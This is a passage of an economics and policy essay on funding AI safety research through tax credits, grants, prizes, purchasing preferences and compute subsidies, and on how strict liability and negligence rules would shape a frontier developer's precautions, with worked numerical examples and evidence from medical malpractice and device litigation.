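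Narotzki reports that the 2025 draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's framework would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them as the field develops, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. Their list includes alignment research, tests against deliberate attacks and methods for explaining a model's decisions. The draft would also require detailed records of safety work, according to a summary on Arbel's website. A tax inspector could use these records to confirm that a company paid for a project, but would need technical advice to judge what the project was for.

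Work that improves both safety and capability may still deserve support if its safety benefits are large enough, but it can also help a developer move faster in a race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds in a theoretical model that subsidies for a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals often improve safety, whereas subsidies for one that is only somewhat more concerned can often be harmful. The model concerns the price of computing power, so it doesn't directly test a credit for safety research. But it gives a reason to worry about credits for work a company would have done anyway, because they leave the company with more money for the race.

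### Companies with no taxable profit

A developer that owes no corporation tax can't use an ordinary credit straight away. If it carries a $10m credit forward and uses it five years later, the credit is worth about $6.8m today at a discount rate of 8%. A 25% credit is then worth about as much as a 17% credit used immediately, and a company that never makes a profit gets nothing from it. The immediate deduction for research costs makes this problem more common, because it reduces the taxable profits of companies whose research budgets are growing.

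Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for companies that operate at a loss. With a refundable credit, the government pays the company in cash if it owes too little tax to use the credit. A company can sell a transferable credit to a profitable business, usually for less than its face value. A refundable credit gives the strongest incentive, but it lets a company collect public money for spending it has relabelled as safety research, without ever earning a profit.

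The United States already lets small start-ups use the ordinary research credit against payroll taxes. A Senate bill from May 2025 would gradually raise the limit on refundable credits for new and small businesses to $750,000 by 2035, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The higher limit could matter to a small company that builds safety tools, but it is less than a tenth of the $10m credit in the example above.

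### What became of the proposals in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to include its credit in the large tax and spending law of 2025. Axios reported in March that the group was about to lobby Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI regulation but might find a financial incentive easier to accept. The law passed in July without the credit, though it included the immediate deduction for domestic research, which benefits both safety and capability work. Most of the political argument over AI in the bill concerned a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

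Later bills used tax credits for other purposes. The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a credit of 30% of the cost of teaching staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the American Leadership in AI Act, which has a 50% credit for cybersecurity training. Neither credit pays a developer to study the dangers of its own models, though training employees may reduce some mistakes.

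The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a draft federal bill, relies on standards, safety incident reports and public testing. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the bill would authorise $100m a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2027 to 2029, ten times the maximum in the 2026 budget. The money would go to a public body instead of developers.

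By August 2026 some legislators had moved from rewarding AI developers to proposing taxes on them. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reported a bill to tax large developers for layoffs caused by AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from the same month, shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Congress does not appear to have enacted a tax credit for AI safety research.

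## Grants, prizes and public purchases for safety research

A tax credit lets companies choose the projects, and they will usually favour research that nearly pays for itself. A government that pays for research directly can choose the topic, fund universities and non-profits, and require researchers to publish their results. Safety knowledge is a public good, so one published method can lower costs for every developer.

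### What a cheaper method is worth

Suppose public research makes the example developer's extended programme cheaper but no more effective. The table compares a developer that faces no tax or liability with one that pays for the full expected harm, for example through a Pigouvian tax.

| Cost of extended programme | Developer's total cost without tax or liability | Its choice | Developer's total cost if it bears the full harm | Its choice |
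|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80m | $86m | No programme | $140m | Extended |
| $40m | $46m | No programme | $100m | Extended |
| $13m | $19m | Extended | $73m | Extended |

Without tax or liability, a developer that does nothing expects to lose $20m. The extended programme would reduce that expected loss to $6m, so the developer adopts it only if it costs less than $14m. Halving the cost from $80m to $40m therefore doesn't change its decision. A developer that already bears the full harm would run the programme even at $80m, so halving the cost only saves it $40m.

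Ordinary improvements are therefore worth more where developers already pay for harm. If five such developers each saved $40m, a $50m research project would save them $200m in total. Developers who didn't have to pay for harm would ignore the new method. A breakthrough that cut the cost to $13m would help even then, because each model's total cost to society would fall from $200m to $73m.

Cheaper safety work can also make a useful model worth releasing. With a full Pigouvian tax, the example developer would hold back a model that earned $120m because its total cost would be $140m. If the extended programme cost $40m, the total would fall to $100m and the developer could release the model at a profit.

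### Who bears the risk of failure

Governments can support safety research in several ways, which differ in who loses money if the work fails and how much officials need to know at the start.

| Form of support | Who bears the cost of failure | What the government must specify beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The government | The topic and the researchers, but not the result |
| Subsidised computing power | The government for the computing, the researchers for the rest | Who may use it and for what |
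| Prize or advance purchase commitment | The researchers or their investors | The result and a test for it |
| Preference in government purchasing | The developer | A safety standard and a way to verify it |

Suppose a project costs $10m and has a 20% chance of success. With grants, the government pays for five attempts on average, or $50m per success. With a prize, an attempt is worthwhile only if the team expects to receive at least $50m for succeeding. The average cost to the government is the same, but a prize requires each team to find $10m that it will probably lose. A university department could rarely do that, so prizes tend to suit companies and well-funded laboratories.

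An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn for such a commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suppliers took up the offer, but some of the vaccines were already close to approval, so the case is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can start new research.

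Vaccines have an agreed test, since a trial can show whether they prevent disease. Nobody can yet specify an equivalent test for whether a model will reliably follow human intentions, and a prize for passing imperfect tests would reward models that do well only on those tests.

Narrower goals are more suitable for prizes. One possible example is a firewall with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he wanted to build one. The proof would cover every case, and a small, trusted program could check it, so a prize committee wouldn't have to rely on a sample of tests. The proof still wouldn't show that the specification itself was adequate.

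### Government purchasing and public honours

Arbel's "catalytic regulation" proposal in AI Frontiers includes an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that lead on safety. They would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. Arbel compares this with Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. The comparison is loose, because priority in purchasing does not guarantee a sale.

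The value of such a preference depends on how much it improves a company's chances of winning. Suppose a government contract would earn the example developer $200m in profit, and the extended programme raised its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The preference would be worth $40m, less than the programme's net cost of $66m. It would be worth even less if competitors also qualified, although the government would then have persuaded several companies to become safer.

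Government demand may also be too small to influence the largest developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4bn from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7bn a year across all suppliers and recipients. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But Arbel in effect argues that federal purchasing can matter a great deal even to market leaders, citing Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. That dispute also suggests a weakness, since a government can use its purchasing power for aims unrelated to safety.

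Arbel would add a presidential medal for safety research, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year on condition that they publish some of their methods. His model is the Baldrige Award for quality, which carries no cash prize. A study estimated that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned the study. Arbel also notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Workplaces need a good safety record to join, so the difference doesn't show how much the recognition reduced injuries.

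He thinks prestige is hard to game because a company cannot consistently fake the achievements needed to lead a public safety ranking. This seems doubtful for rankings based on current tests. Generally capable models score better on many of these tests, so the most capable model could win without any special effort on safety.

### British grant programmes

The Alignment Project is a fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It began in July 2025 with just over £15m and had grown to £27m by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, about one for every thirteen applicants.

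Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and recipients could also get computing credits. Three of the projects illustrate the variety:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory affect its behaviour.
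- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

A tax credit would probably not have paid for any of these, because none of the teams belongs to a large developer with a tax bill.

Developers supply some of the fund's money. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI says its money does not influence the choice of projects. A shared fund is one way to address free-riding, but contributions are voluntary. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to criticise a contributor.

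The UK AI Security Institute has announced how many applications it received and how many grants it awarded, but it has not reported any measured effect on the safety of AI systems, which is understandable so soon after the grants began. A more immediate concern is whether the programme will continue. In February the institute said applications for another round would open in the summer, but a later version of its *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

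ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59m programme that supports mathematical methods for proving that software and control systems are safe. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists recipients at Oxford, York, Edinburgh and other universities, as well as independent researchers. One applied project, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The interviews and models are concrete outputs, but they are not yet evidence of fewer accidents.

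ARIA originally set aside £18m to train specialised AI models that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition for this money because Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial progress to produce many of the same abilities soon. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA moved the £18m to the tools themselves. It also cancelled a second round of projects in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity.

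ARIA thus avoided paying for work that the market was about to do anyway. It could do so because it had not promised to reward a particular result. A prize or purchase commitment would have been harder to withdraw, since teams might already have invested their own money in reaching the target. But researchers may be reluctant to join a public programme that changes direction so quickly.

ARIA has also committed nearly £50m to Scaling Trust, a programme to help AI agents deal with one another securely. Recipients include teams at Cambridge and Edinburgh, and their work is open source by default. ARIA plans to test the resulting tools against deliberate attacks in a competition.

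These sums are tiny beside developers' budgets. The three British programmes total about £136m, or roughly $180m, spread over several years. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which is more than $180m every four days. The comparison is imperfect, because most of that spending does not go to safety research and a mathematician needs far less computing power than a frontier model does. The number of safety staff at developers may be a better comparison, but outsiders can only estimate it. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If that is even roughly right, 60 additional projects substantially increase the number of people working on safety.

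### When cheaper computing power makes a race more dangerous

Grants to universities leave the race between developers largely unchanged, but cheap computing power for developers could alter it. Jensen analyses this effect in the 2023 model of compute prices. In that paper, "safety tax" means the performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe, not a payment to the government. The extra computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring uses is a safety tax in this sense.

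Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means the developer avoids one nine times out of ten. The exponent θ determines the size of the safety tax. If θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a fixed reward unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

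If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. Safety is then multiplied by 0.84, so odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a safe outcome fall to about 7.6 to 1. The system becomes more dangerous despite the doubled safety effort because the extra performance creates more risk than the extra effort removes.

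For identical developers, Jensen finds that cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever:

θ > α ÷ β

Below that level it increases safety. Developers can soften the effect by changing how they divide their computing power. Suppose two identical developers have the exponents above, only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster costs each developer as much as winning would earn. If the probability of a safe outcome starts at 90%, halving the price of computing power reduces it to about 89.4%.

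A subsidy for only one developer also changes the gap between competitors. In one of Jensen's comparisons, one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and the subsidy halves the price for its recipient. When the safety tax is high, the safest choice is to subsidise neither. Helping the weaker developer is then worse for safety than helping the leader, because close rivals have more reason to cut corners and a leader with a larger advantage can afford to spend more on safety. When the safety tax is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because a developer that falls far behind is tempted to neglect safety.

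A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster extremely unlikely, because once the others can no longer compete, the recipient can stop racing and use its cheap computing power for safety. The government must be willing to create a near-monopoly. This result also assumes that the reward for winning is fixed, since a developer that valued greater performance for its own sake would keep pushing ahead.

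Subsidising the most careful developer can fail to improve safety because its rivals react. In the model, the subsidy makes that developer more competitive, and a less careful rival may respond by moving computing power from safety to performance. The careful developer's extra safety work may not make up for this, particularly if either company could cause a disaster. Jensen finds that subsidising the developer that believes safety is harder to achieve is reliably better only if the two disagree strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster.

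If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one. That developer then feels less pressure to race, while the careful one is less willing to sacrifice safety to keep up. Governments have good reason not to follow this advice literally, because companies could get subsidies by appearing reckless.

Jensen tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values but did not prove them. The model has only one input and one round of competition, assumes that developers know each other's abilities, and leaves out developers that care about safety for its own sake. The value of θ for frontier AI is unknown, so a government cannot use the model to predict whether cheaper computing power would help or harm. The model does show why subsidizing a careful company doesn't necessarily improve safety.

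### Paying for safety or paying a developer

The conditions attached to public money largely determine whether it supports safety or the race to build more powerful models. If a government gave the example developer $80m with no conditions, doing nothing would still be the developer's cheapest option, and it could spend the money on a more powerful model. The developer would choose the extended programme for just over $66m if the government paid only for that programme and could verify it. But if a Pigouvian tax had already led the developer to run the programme, the same payment would only give it more money for the race.

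Computing subsidies could carry similar conditions. Jensen suggests studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety. But even a small discount for the largest companies would be expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800bn. A 1% subsidy would therefore cost about $8bn, more than 40 times as much as the three British programmes together.

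A published safety method helps all developers equally. In Jensen's model, it would raise A, the safety that developers get from a given amount of computing power. Jensen does not examine this case, but under the model's formulas, doubling A raises the probability of a safe outcome from 90% to about 92.5% for the two identical developers above. It would have risen to 94.7% if the developers had not responded by shifting some computing power towards performance.

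Some published methods also improve performance directly, which makes the result less certain. For example, Dalrymple expected frontier developers to use ARIA's mathematical tools to train models that are better at formal reasoning, and saw this as an advantage because such models would make the tools more useful. The same models might also be better at finding weaknesses in other people's software. A funder can reduce this problem by favouring research that does little to help build more powerful models, such as methods for detecting stolen models or tests for dangerous abilities.

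## How civil liability changes a developer's choice of precautions

Taxes, credits and grants change a developer's costs before anyone is harmed. Civil liability takes effect only afterwards, but a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort law, the part of civil law that covers most accidents, as the current default method of governing frontier AI in the United States, since it almost certainly already applies to some harms without a new statute.

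### From injury to payment

Suppose criminals use a developer's model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Its claim has up to five steps:

1. Duty: the law must require the developer to protect people in the hospital's position from this kind of harm.
2. Breach: under a negligence rule, the hospital must show that the developer took less than reasonable care, for example by skipping a standard test. Strict liability leaves this step out.
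3. Causation: the hospital must show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less damage, without the developer's model or its carelessness.
4. Loss: the hospital proves what the attack cost it, such as lost income and repairs.
5. Award: the court orders the developer to pay compensatory damages, which should leave the hospital as well off as if the attack had never happened.

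In the United States, judges decide questions of law, such as whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide questions of fact, such as whether the developer breached that duty, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Judges also decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous", in which case strict liability applies. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and argues that courts should treat developing frontier models the same way.

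American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. The economist Steven Shavell rejects the requirement that an activity be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). This requirement could matter for AI, because a dangerous use of AI might stop qualifying for strict liability once many companies had adopted it.

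Victims can also sue under product liability. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), product liability began as strict liability but has moved towards negligence for faults in a product's design or warnings. The victim has to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a different design or should have given a better warning. Makers are still truly strictly liable only for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from what its maker intended. Dangerous behaviour in an AI model would probably count as a design fault in most cases, since every copy of the model has it.

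### Strict liability and negligence for the example developer

An accident with the example developer's model would cost outsiders $18bn. We assume for now that the developer could pay this in full and that victims win every justified claim. The table shows the developer's total cost under each rule if courts treat the extended programme as reasonable care.

| Safety programme | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
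|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $200m | $200m |
| Basic | $42m | $150m | $150m |
| Extended | $86m | $140m | $86m |
| Maximal | $205m | $250m | $205m |

The developer chooses the extended programme under both rules. Strict liability costs it the same on average as a Pigouvian tax, but doesn't require the government to estimate the probability of an accident. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm. The developer has to estimate the risk itself, and it usually knows more about its model than any official does.

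Under negligence, the developer pays nothing to victims if it has run the extended programme, so its total cost is $86m. But the court must work out which precautions were worth their cost and whether the developer took them. If the court accepted the basic programme as reasonable because competitors did no more, the developer would run only that programme. An excessive standard would do less harm in this example. If the court required the maximal programme, the developer would still choose the extended one and pay for any accident, because that would cost it $140m instead of $205m.

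Courts can also demand only precautions they can observe. Shavell's example of one they can't is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Similarly, an AI developer's staff might run every required test but pay too little attention to a worrying result, which a court would find difficult to detect. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to take even precautions that nobody else can observe.

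Negligence weakens if victims often fail to prove fault. If they succeed with probability d, the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars are:

no programme = 20 + 180d

basic programme = 42 + 108d

extended programme = 86

The developer chooses no programme if d is below about 31%, the basic one if d is between 31% and 41%, and the extended one if d is higher. If courts also wrongly blamed a developer with the extended programme for a fifth of its accidents, the upper threshold would rise from 41% to about 51%.

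Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims still have to prove causation. If they can do so with probability c, the extended programme costs the developer 86 + 54c, and it is the cheapest choice only if c is above about 81%. This threshold is higher than under negligence because meeting the negligence standard frees the developer from all liability, whereas under strict liability extra safety work only makes accidents less likely. Strict liability can therefore be the weaker incentive to take care. Suppose victims can prove causation 70% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the extended one if victims could also prove fault in 70% of those cases, since they would then prove both 49% of the time. If they could prove fault in only half of those cases, the developer would choose the basic programme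 under either rule.

### Whether to release the model at all

Strict liability has a clearer advantage when a developer decides whether to release a model. Suppose a release would earn the example developer $130m before these costs, and this is the model's whole value to society. Under negligence, the developer would run the extended programme, release the model and keep $44m. But the full cost of the release is $140m, including $54m of expected harm to outsiders, so society would lose $10m. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay the full $140m if it released the model, so it would hold the model back. Negligence is still a large improvement on no liability, under which the developer would release the model without a safety programme and society would lose $70m.

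Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that this problem is general. Under negligence, a taxi company whose drivers are careful isn't liable for the pedestrians they still hit, so its fares don't cover those injuries. Because fares are too low, people take too many taxis, which causes too many accidents. Under strict liability, the fare rises by the expected harm per ride. If the example developer sold 54 trillion tokens and its $54m of expected harm grew with use, strict liability would add about $1 to the price of a million tokens.

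Courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether a company should have carried out an activity at all, although in principle they could. Weil points out that a court would ask whether a driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, he expects courts to examine a developer's tests, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood model.

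Strict liability and negligence differ less when the victims are customers, because customers will pay less for a product they know to be risky. In Shavell's model, customers buy too much under negligence only if they underestimate the risk, and strict liability corrects this by including the harm in the price. The case for strict liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, who cannot respond to the risk by paying less for the product.

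Victims' own behaviour also affects accidents. A hospital that expected full compensation might spend less on protecting its computers. Courts can refuse to compensate careless victims, but the hospital would still have little reason to limit its exposure in other ways, such as by connecting fewer machines to the internet. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activities, because each side would need to bear the whole loss to have that incentive. Strict liability is better when the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's. This seems likely for frontier AI, since strangers can do little to avoid models that other people use.

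### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Even developers often can't explain why their AI model gave a particular answer, and a victim knows less still because the developer has the test results and records. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests using those records as evidence of fault. If a developer identified a danger in its own risk assessment and ignored it, a court could treat this as a breach. The paper draws an analogy to a famous case in which tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings because radios were available, even though this was not yet customary. A developer might respond by writing fewer honest risk assessments, so this approach probably works best if developers also have to keep records.

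Courts could instead make the developer prove that it was careful. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) supports this for opaque systems and argues that the developer should also have to show that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. If this change raised victims' chance of winning from 30% to 45%, the example developer would move from no programme to the extended one.

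Users who want to misuse a model can often get round its safeguards with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to make the model ignore them. Weil thinks a developer that had done all the usual safety work would probably not be liable if someone used a jailbreak to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that jailbreaks still work after more than twenty years of research on such attacks. If no known precaution would have stopped the attack, a victim cannot easily show that the developer neglected one. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to find a new precaution or postpone the release.

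The case for holding developers responsible is weaker if someone else deliberately removed their safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes shifting some liability from the developer to the deployer or user in such cases. This seems fair if the developer made the safeguards hard to remove, but less so if it knew customers could easily disable them.

Harm spread across many people may never reach a court. If a faulty model costs two million people $50 each, the total harm is $100m, but nobody will spend thousands of dollars on a lawsuit to recover $50. In his 2005 survey, Shavell explains that victims compare the cost of suing with their own possible award and ignore that their willingness to sue would make companies more careful. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, can help if the victims and their losses are easy to identify. Even when victims do sue,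 the legal system is expensive, and estimates in the survey suggest that administrative costs are at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. Weil adds that nobody would have the right to sue over some harms to society, such as election interference by AI systems.

A compensation fund can help victims who can't prove who caused their injury. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the US vaccine fund, which gets its money from a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. But a uniform charge, like a flat tax, doesn't reward a developer for taking precautions, so a fund for AI victims would need risk-based contributions to replace the incentive that liability provides.

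### Dividing liability between developers and deployers

Several companies may have contributed to an accident, such as one that trained the model, one that adapted it and one that built it into a product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the standard principle of accident law that liability should fall on the company that can reduce the harm most cheaply.

Suppose a flaw in a model would cause $10m of expected harm in ten deployers' products. The developer could remove the flaw for $2m, while each deployer could block it in its own product for $500,000, or $5m in total. The developer should be liable because it can prevent the same harm for $3m less. But if one deployer has let the model make payments without a spending limit, that deployer should be liable, because it can correct this cheaply and the developer may not know about it.

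The principle is harder to apply when both companies need to act. Suppose the developer and a deployer could each spend $3m on a precaution that would prevent $5m of harm, so society would gain from both. If strict liability divided the damages equally, each precaution would save the company that paid for it only $2.5m, so neither company would act. A negligence rule can solve this problem. If the deployer has taken its precaution and the developer hasn't, the developer alone is at fault and owes the remaining $5m, so it prefers to spend the $3m. The deployer has the same incentive. The court must know what each company should have done, but it doesn't have to divide the damages when only one was careless.

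*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a company with no liability will invest too little even if others are liable. It describes current rules as a poor fit for AI agents. An employee who approves an agent's final step may face liability, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error does not.

US states also differ in how much a victim can collect from each company. Many apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole award from any responsible company. If a developer were 20% at fault for $100m of damage and a deployer 80%, the victim could collect all $100m from the developer, which could then try to recover $80m from the deployer. Other states limit each company's payment to its own share. A third approach exposes a company to the whole award only if its share of fault reaches a threshold. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the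 Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a scenario with a 51% threshold. Small differences in a jury's view of fault can be very expensive under such a rule. In a $100m case, a developer could have to pay $100m rather than $50m if the jury found it 51% at fault instead of 50%.

Developers and deployers can partly undo these rules by contract, since a liable developer can charge higher fees. In Tsoy's model, liability that nobody in the industry bore before can raise or lower safety spending. It makes each accident more expensive, which encourages precautions, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest in it. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the new cost safety work can prevent.

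AI agents make responsibility easier to deny because they choose many of their own steps. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that designers and operators might blame an agent's autonomy to escape liability, and that an operator could benefit from failing to control its agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts examine who did the planning. If the AI was a simple tool with a defect, ordinary product liability would apply. If it planned and carried out a long task much as an independent contractor would, the developer could be liable. Courts would need detailed records to tell these cases apart, and the paper accepts that strict liability compensates victims better without them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests registering which company controls each part of a system, so that a court could hold that company responsible if the part fails.

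### Doctors' liability and births

There is little direct evidence on how liability affects AI developers, but economists have studied its effects in medicine. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) used a sample of US birth records from 1989 to 2001 in states that had changed their liability laws. It compared births in the same counties under different laws, controlling for the mother's characteristics and separate trends in each state.

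Two changes to state malpractice law had opposite effects. Some states capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what a careless doctor could cost a hospital or insurer. Others limited joint and several liability, so that a patient could collect the full award only from a defendant who was at least 50% responsible. Currie and MacLeod argue that this made doctors more accountable for their own mistakes, because they could rely less on a rich hospital to pay.

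| Change in the law | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | About 5% more | About 6% more |
| Limit on joint and several liability | About 7% fewer | About 13% fewer |

The laws had no effect on complications that a doctor could do little to prevent, such as a baby in the wrong position. This supports the explanation that doctors changed how carefully they worked. A caesarean paid about twice as much as a normal delivery, so a doctor with less fear of liability could have had more reason to operate. Many people had expected caps to reduce caesareans instead, because they thought doctors operate to protect themselves from lawsuits. Neither legal change affected the babies' condition immediately after birth.

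The result for caps is less certain than the result for joint liability, because states often passed both reforms together and the effect of caps on complications was less clear when the economists examined each reform separately. *The C-Section Epidemic* (Safrin 2018) also found that women were no less likely to have a caesarean in states with caps, though this comparison of rates is simpler. By contrast, a well-known study of elderly heart patients by Kessler and McClellan, which Currie and MacLeod discuss, found that weaker liability reduced medical spending without making patients' health significantly worse. This suggests that some of the care doctors had provided out of fear of being sued was wasteful.

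The births study suggests that people take more care when they are liable for their own mistakes, and that the division of liability can matter as much as its amount. Doctors still had this incentive even though they were insured and their premiums didn't depend on their individual records. The economists think doctors feared the lost time and damaged reputation that a lawsuit brings, which could also influence a developer. But the study concerns frequent errors with identifiable victims, so it provides little evidence about whether liability would make developers guard against a disaster that has never happened.

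### Lawsuits and innovation in medical devices

Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Its implants had broken apart inside patients. Unable to recover much from Vitek, patients brought 651 lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and earned only a few thousand dollars from it in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40m.

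DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, including those whose products had caused no trouble. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because lawsuits had targeted them directly. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Patents by the material suppliers did not fall noticeably.

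In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1bn a year, but they did not subtract the benefit to patients of avoiding any injuries.

Lawsuits against device makers had narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studies 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type. These groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. The company's competitors also introduced fewer such products, though the drop was smaller. The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after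 the lawsuits did. The companies kept patenting as much as before, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

The economists used two legal differences between devices to check whether the lawsuits caused the slowdown. For some devices, the US regulator had kept injury reports out of its public database, which made lawsuits less likely. A 2008 Supreme Court decision also protected devices that had passed the strictest approval process. Both comparisons confirmed the main result. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that liability increases innovation on average. Large American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research, and medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability.

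### Would liability hold back useful AI?

Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the DuPont problem could recur. Like DuPont, a frontier developer supplies a general-purpose product to many industries, and some of its customers are start-ups that could go bankrupt after an accident. If medical companies provided 1% of a developer's revenue but led to most of the lawsuits against it, the developer might forbid medical uses, including those that would save lives.

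But DuPont did not help design the implants and could do little to make them safer. A developer trains its model, tests it and decides which safeguards to include. It can prevent many harms more cheaply than anyone else, so a complete exemption like the one for material suppliers would remove a useful incentive. A company that only rents computers to an AI developer seems closer to DuPont's position.

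Weil argues that liability would slow AI only where it should, when a new model's expected damages approach its benefits. If the benefits far exceed the risks, customers would pay a price that covers the damages, and developers would release the model little later than they would without liability. This argument is persuasive if courts estimate harm accurately and developers collect most of the benefits they create, but neither is certain.

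Suppose the $130m model were also worth $30m more to customers than they paid for it. Its total value to society would be $160m, which is $20m more than its full cost, but under strict liability the developer still wouldn't release it. Under negligence the developer would, because a careful developer doesn't pay for the remaining $54m of expected harm. Negligence works like a hidden subsidy for releases. In this example, the subsidy is the right size only if the benefits that the developer can't charge for are also worth $54m.

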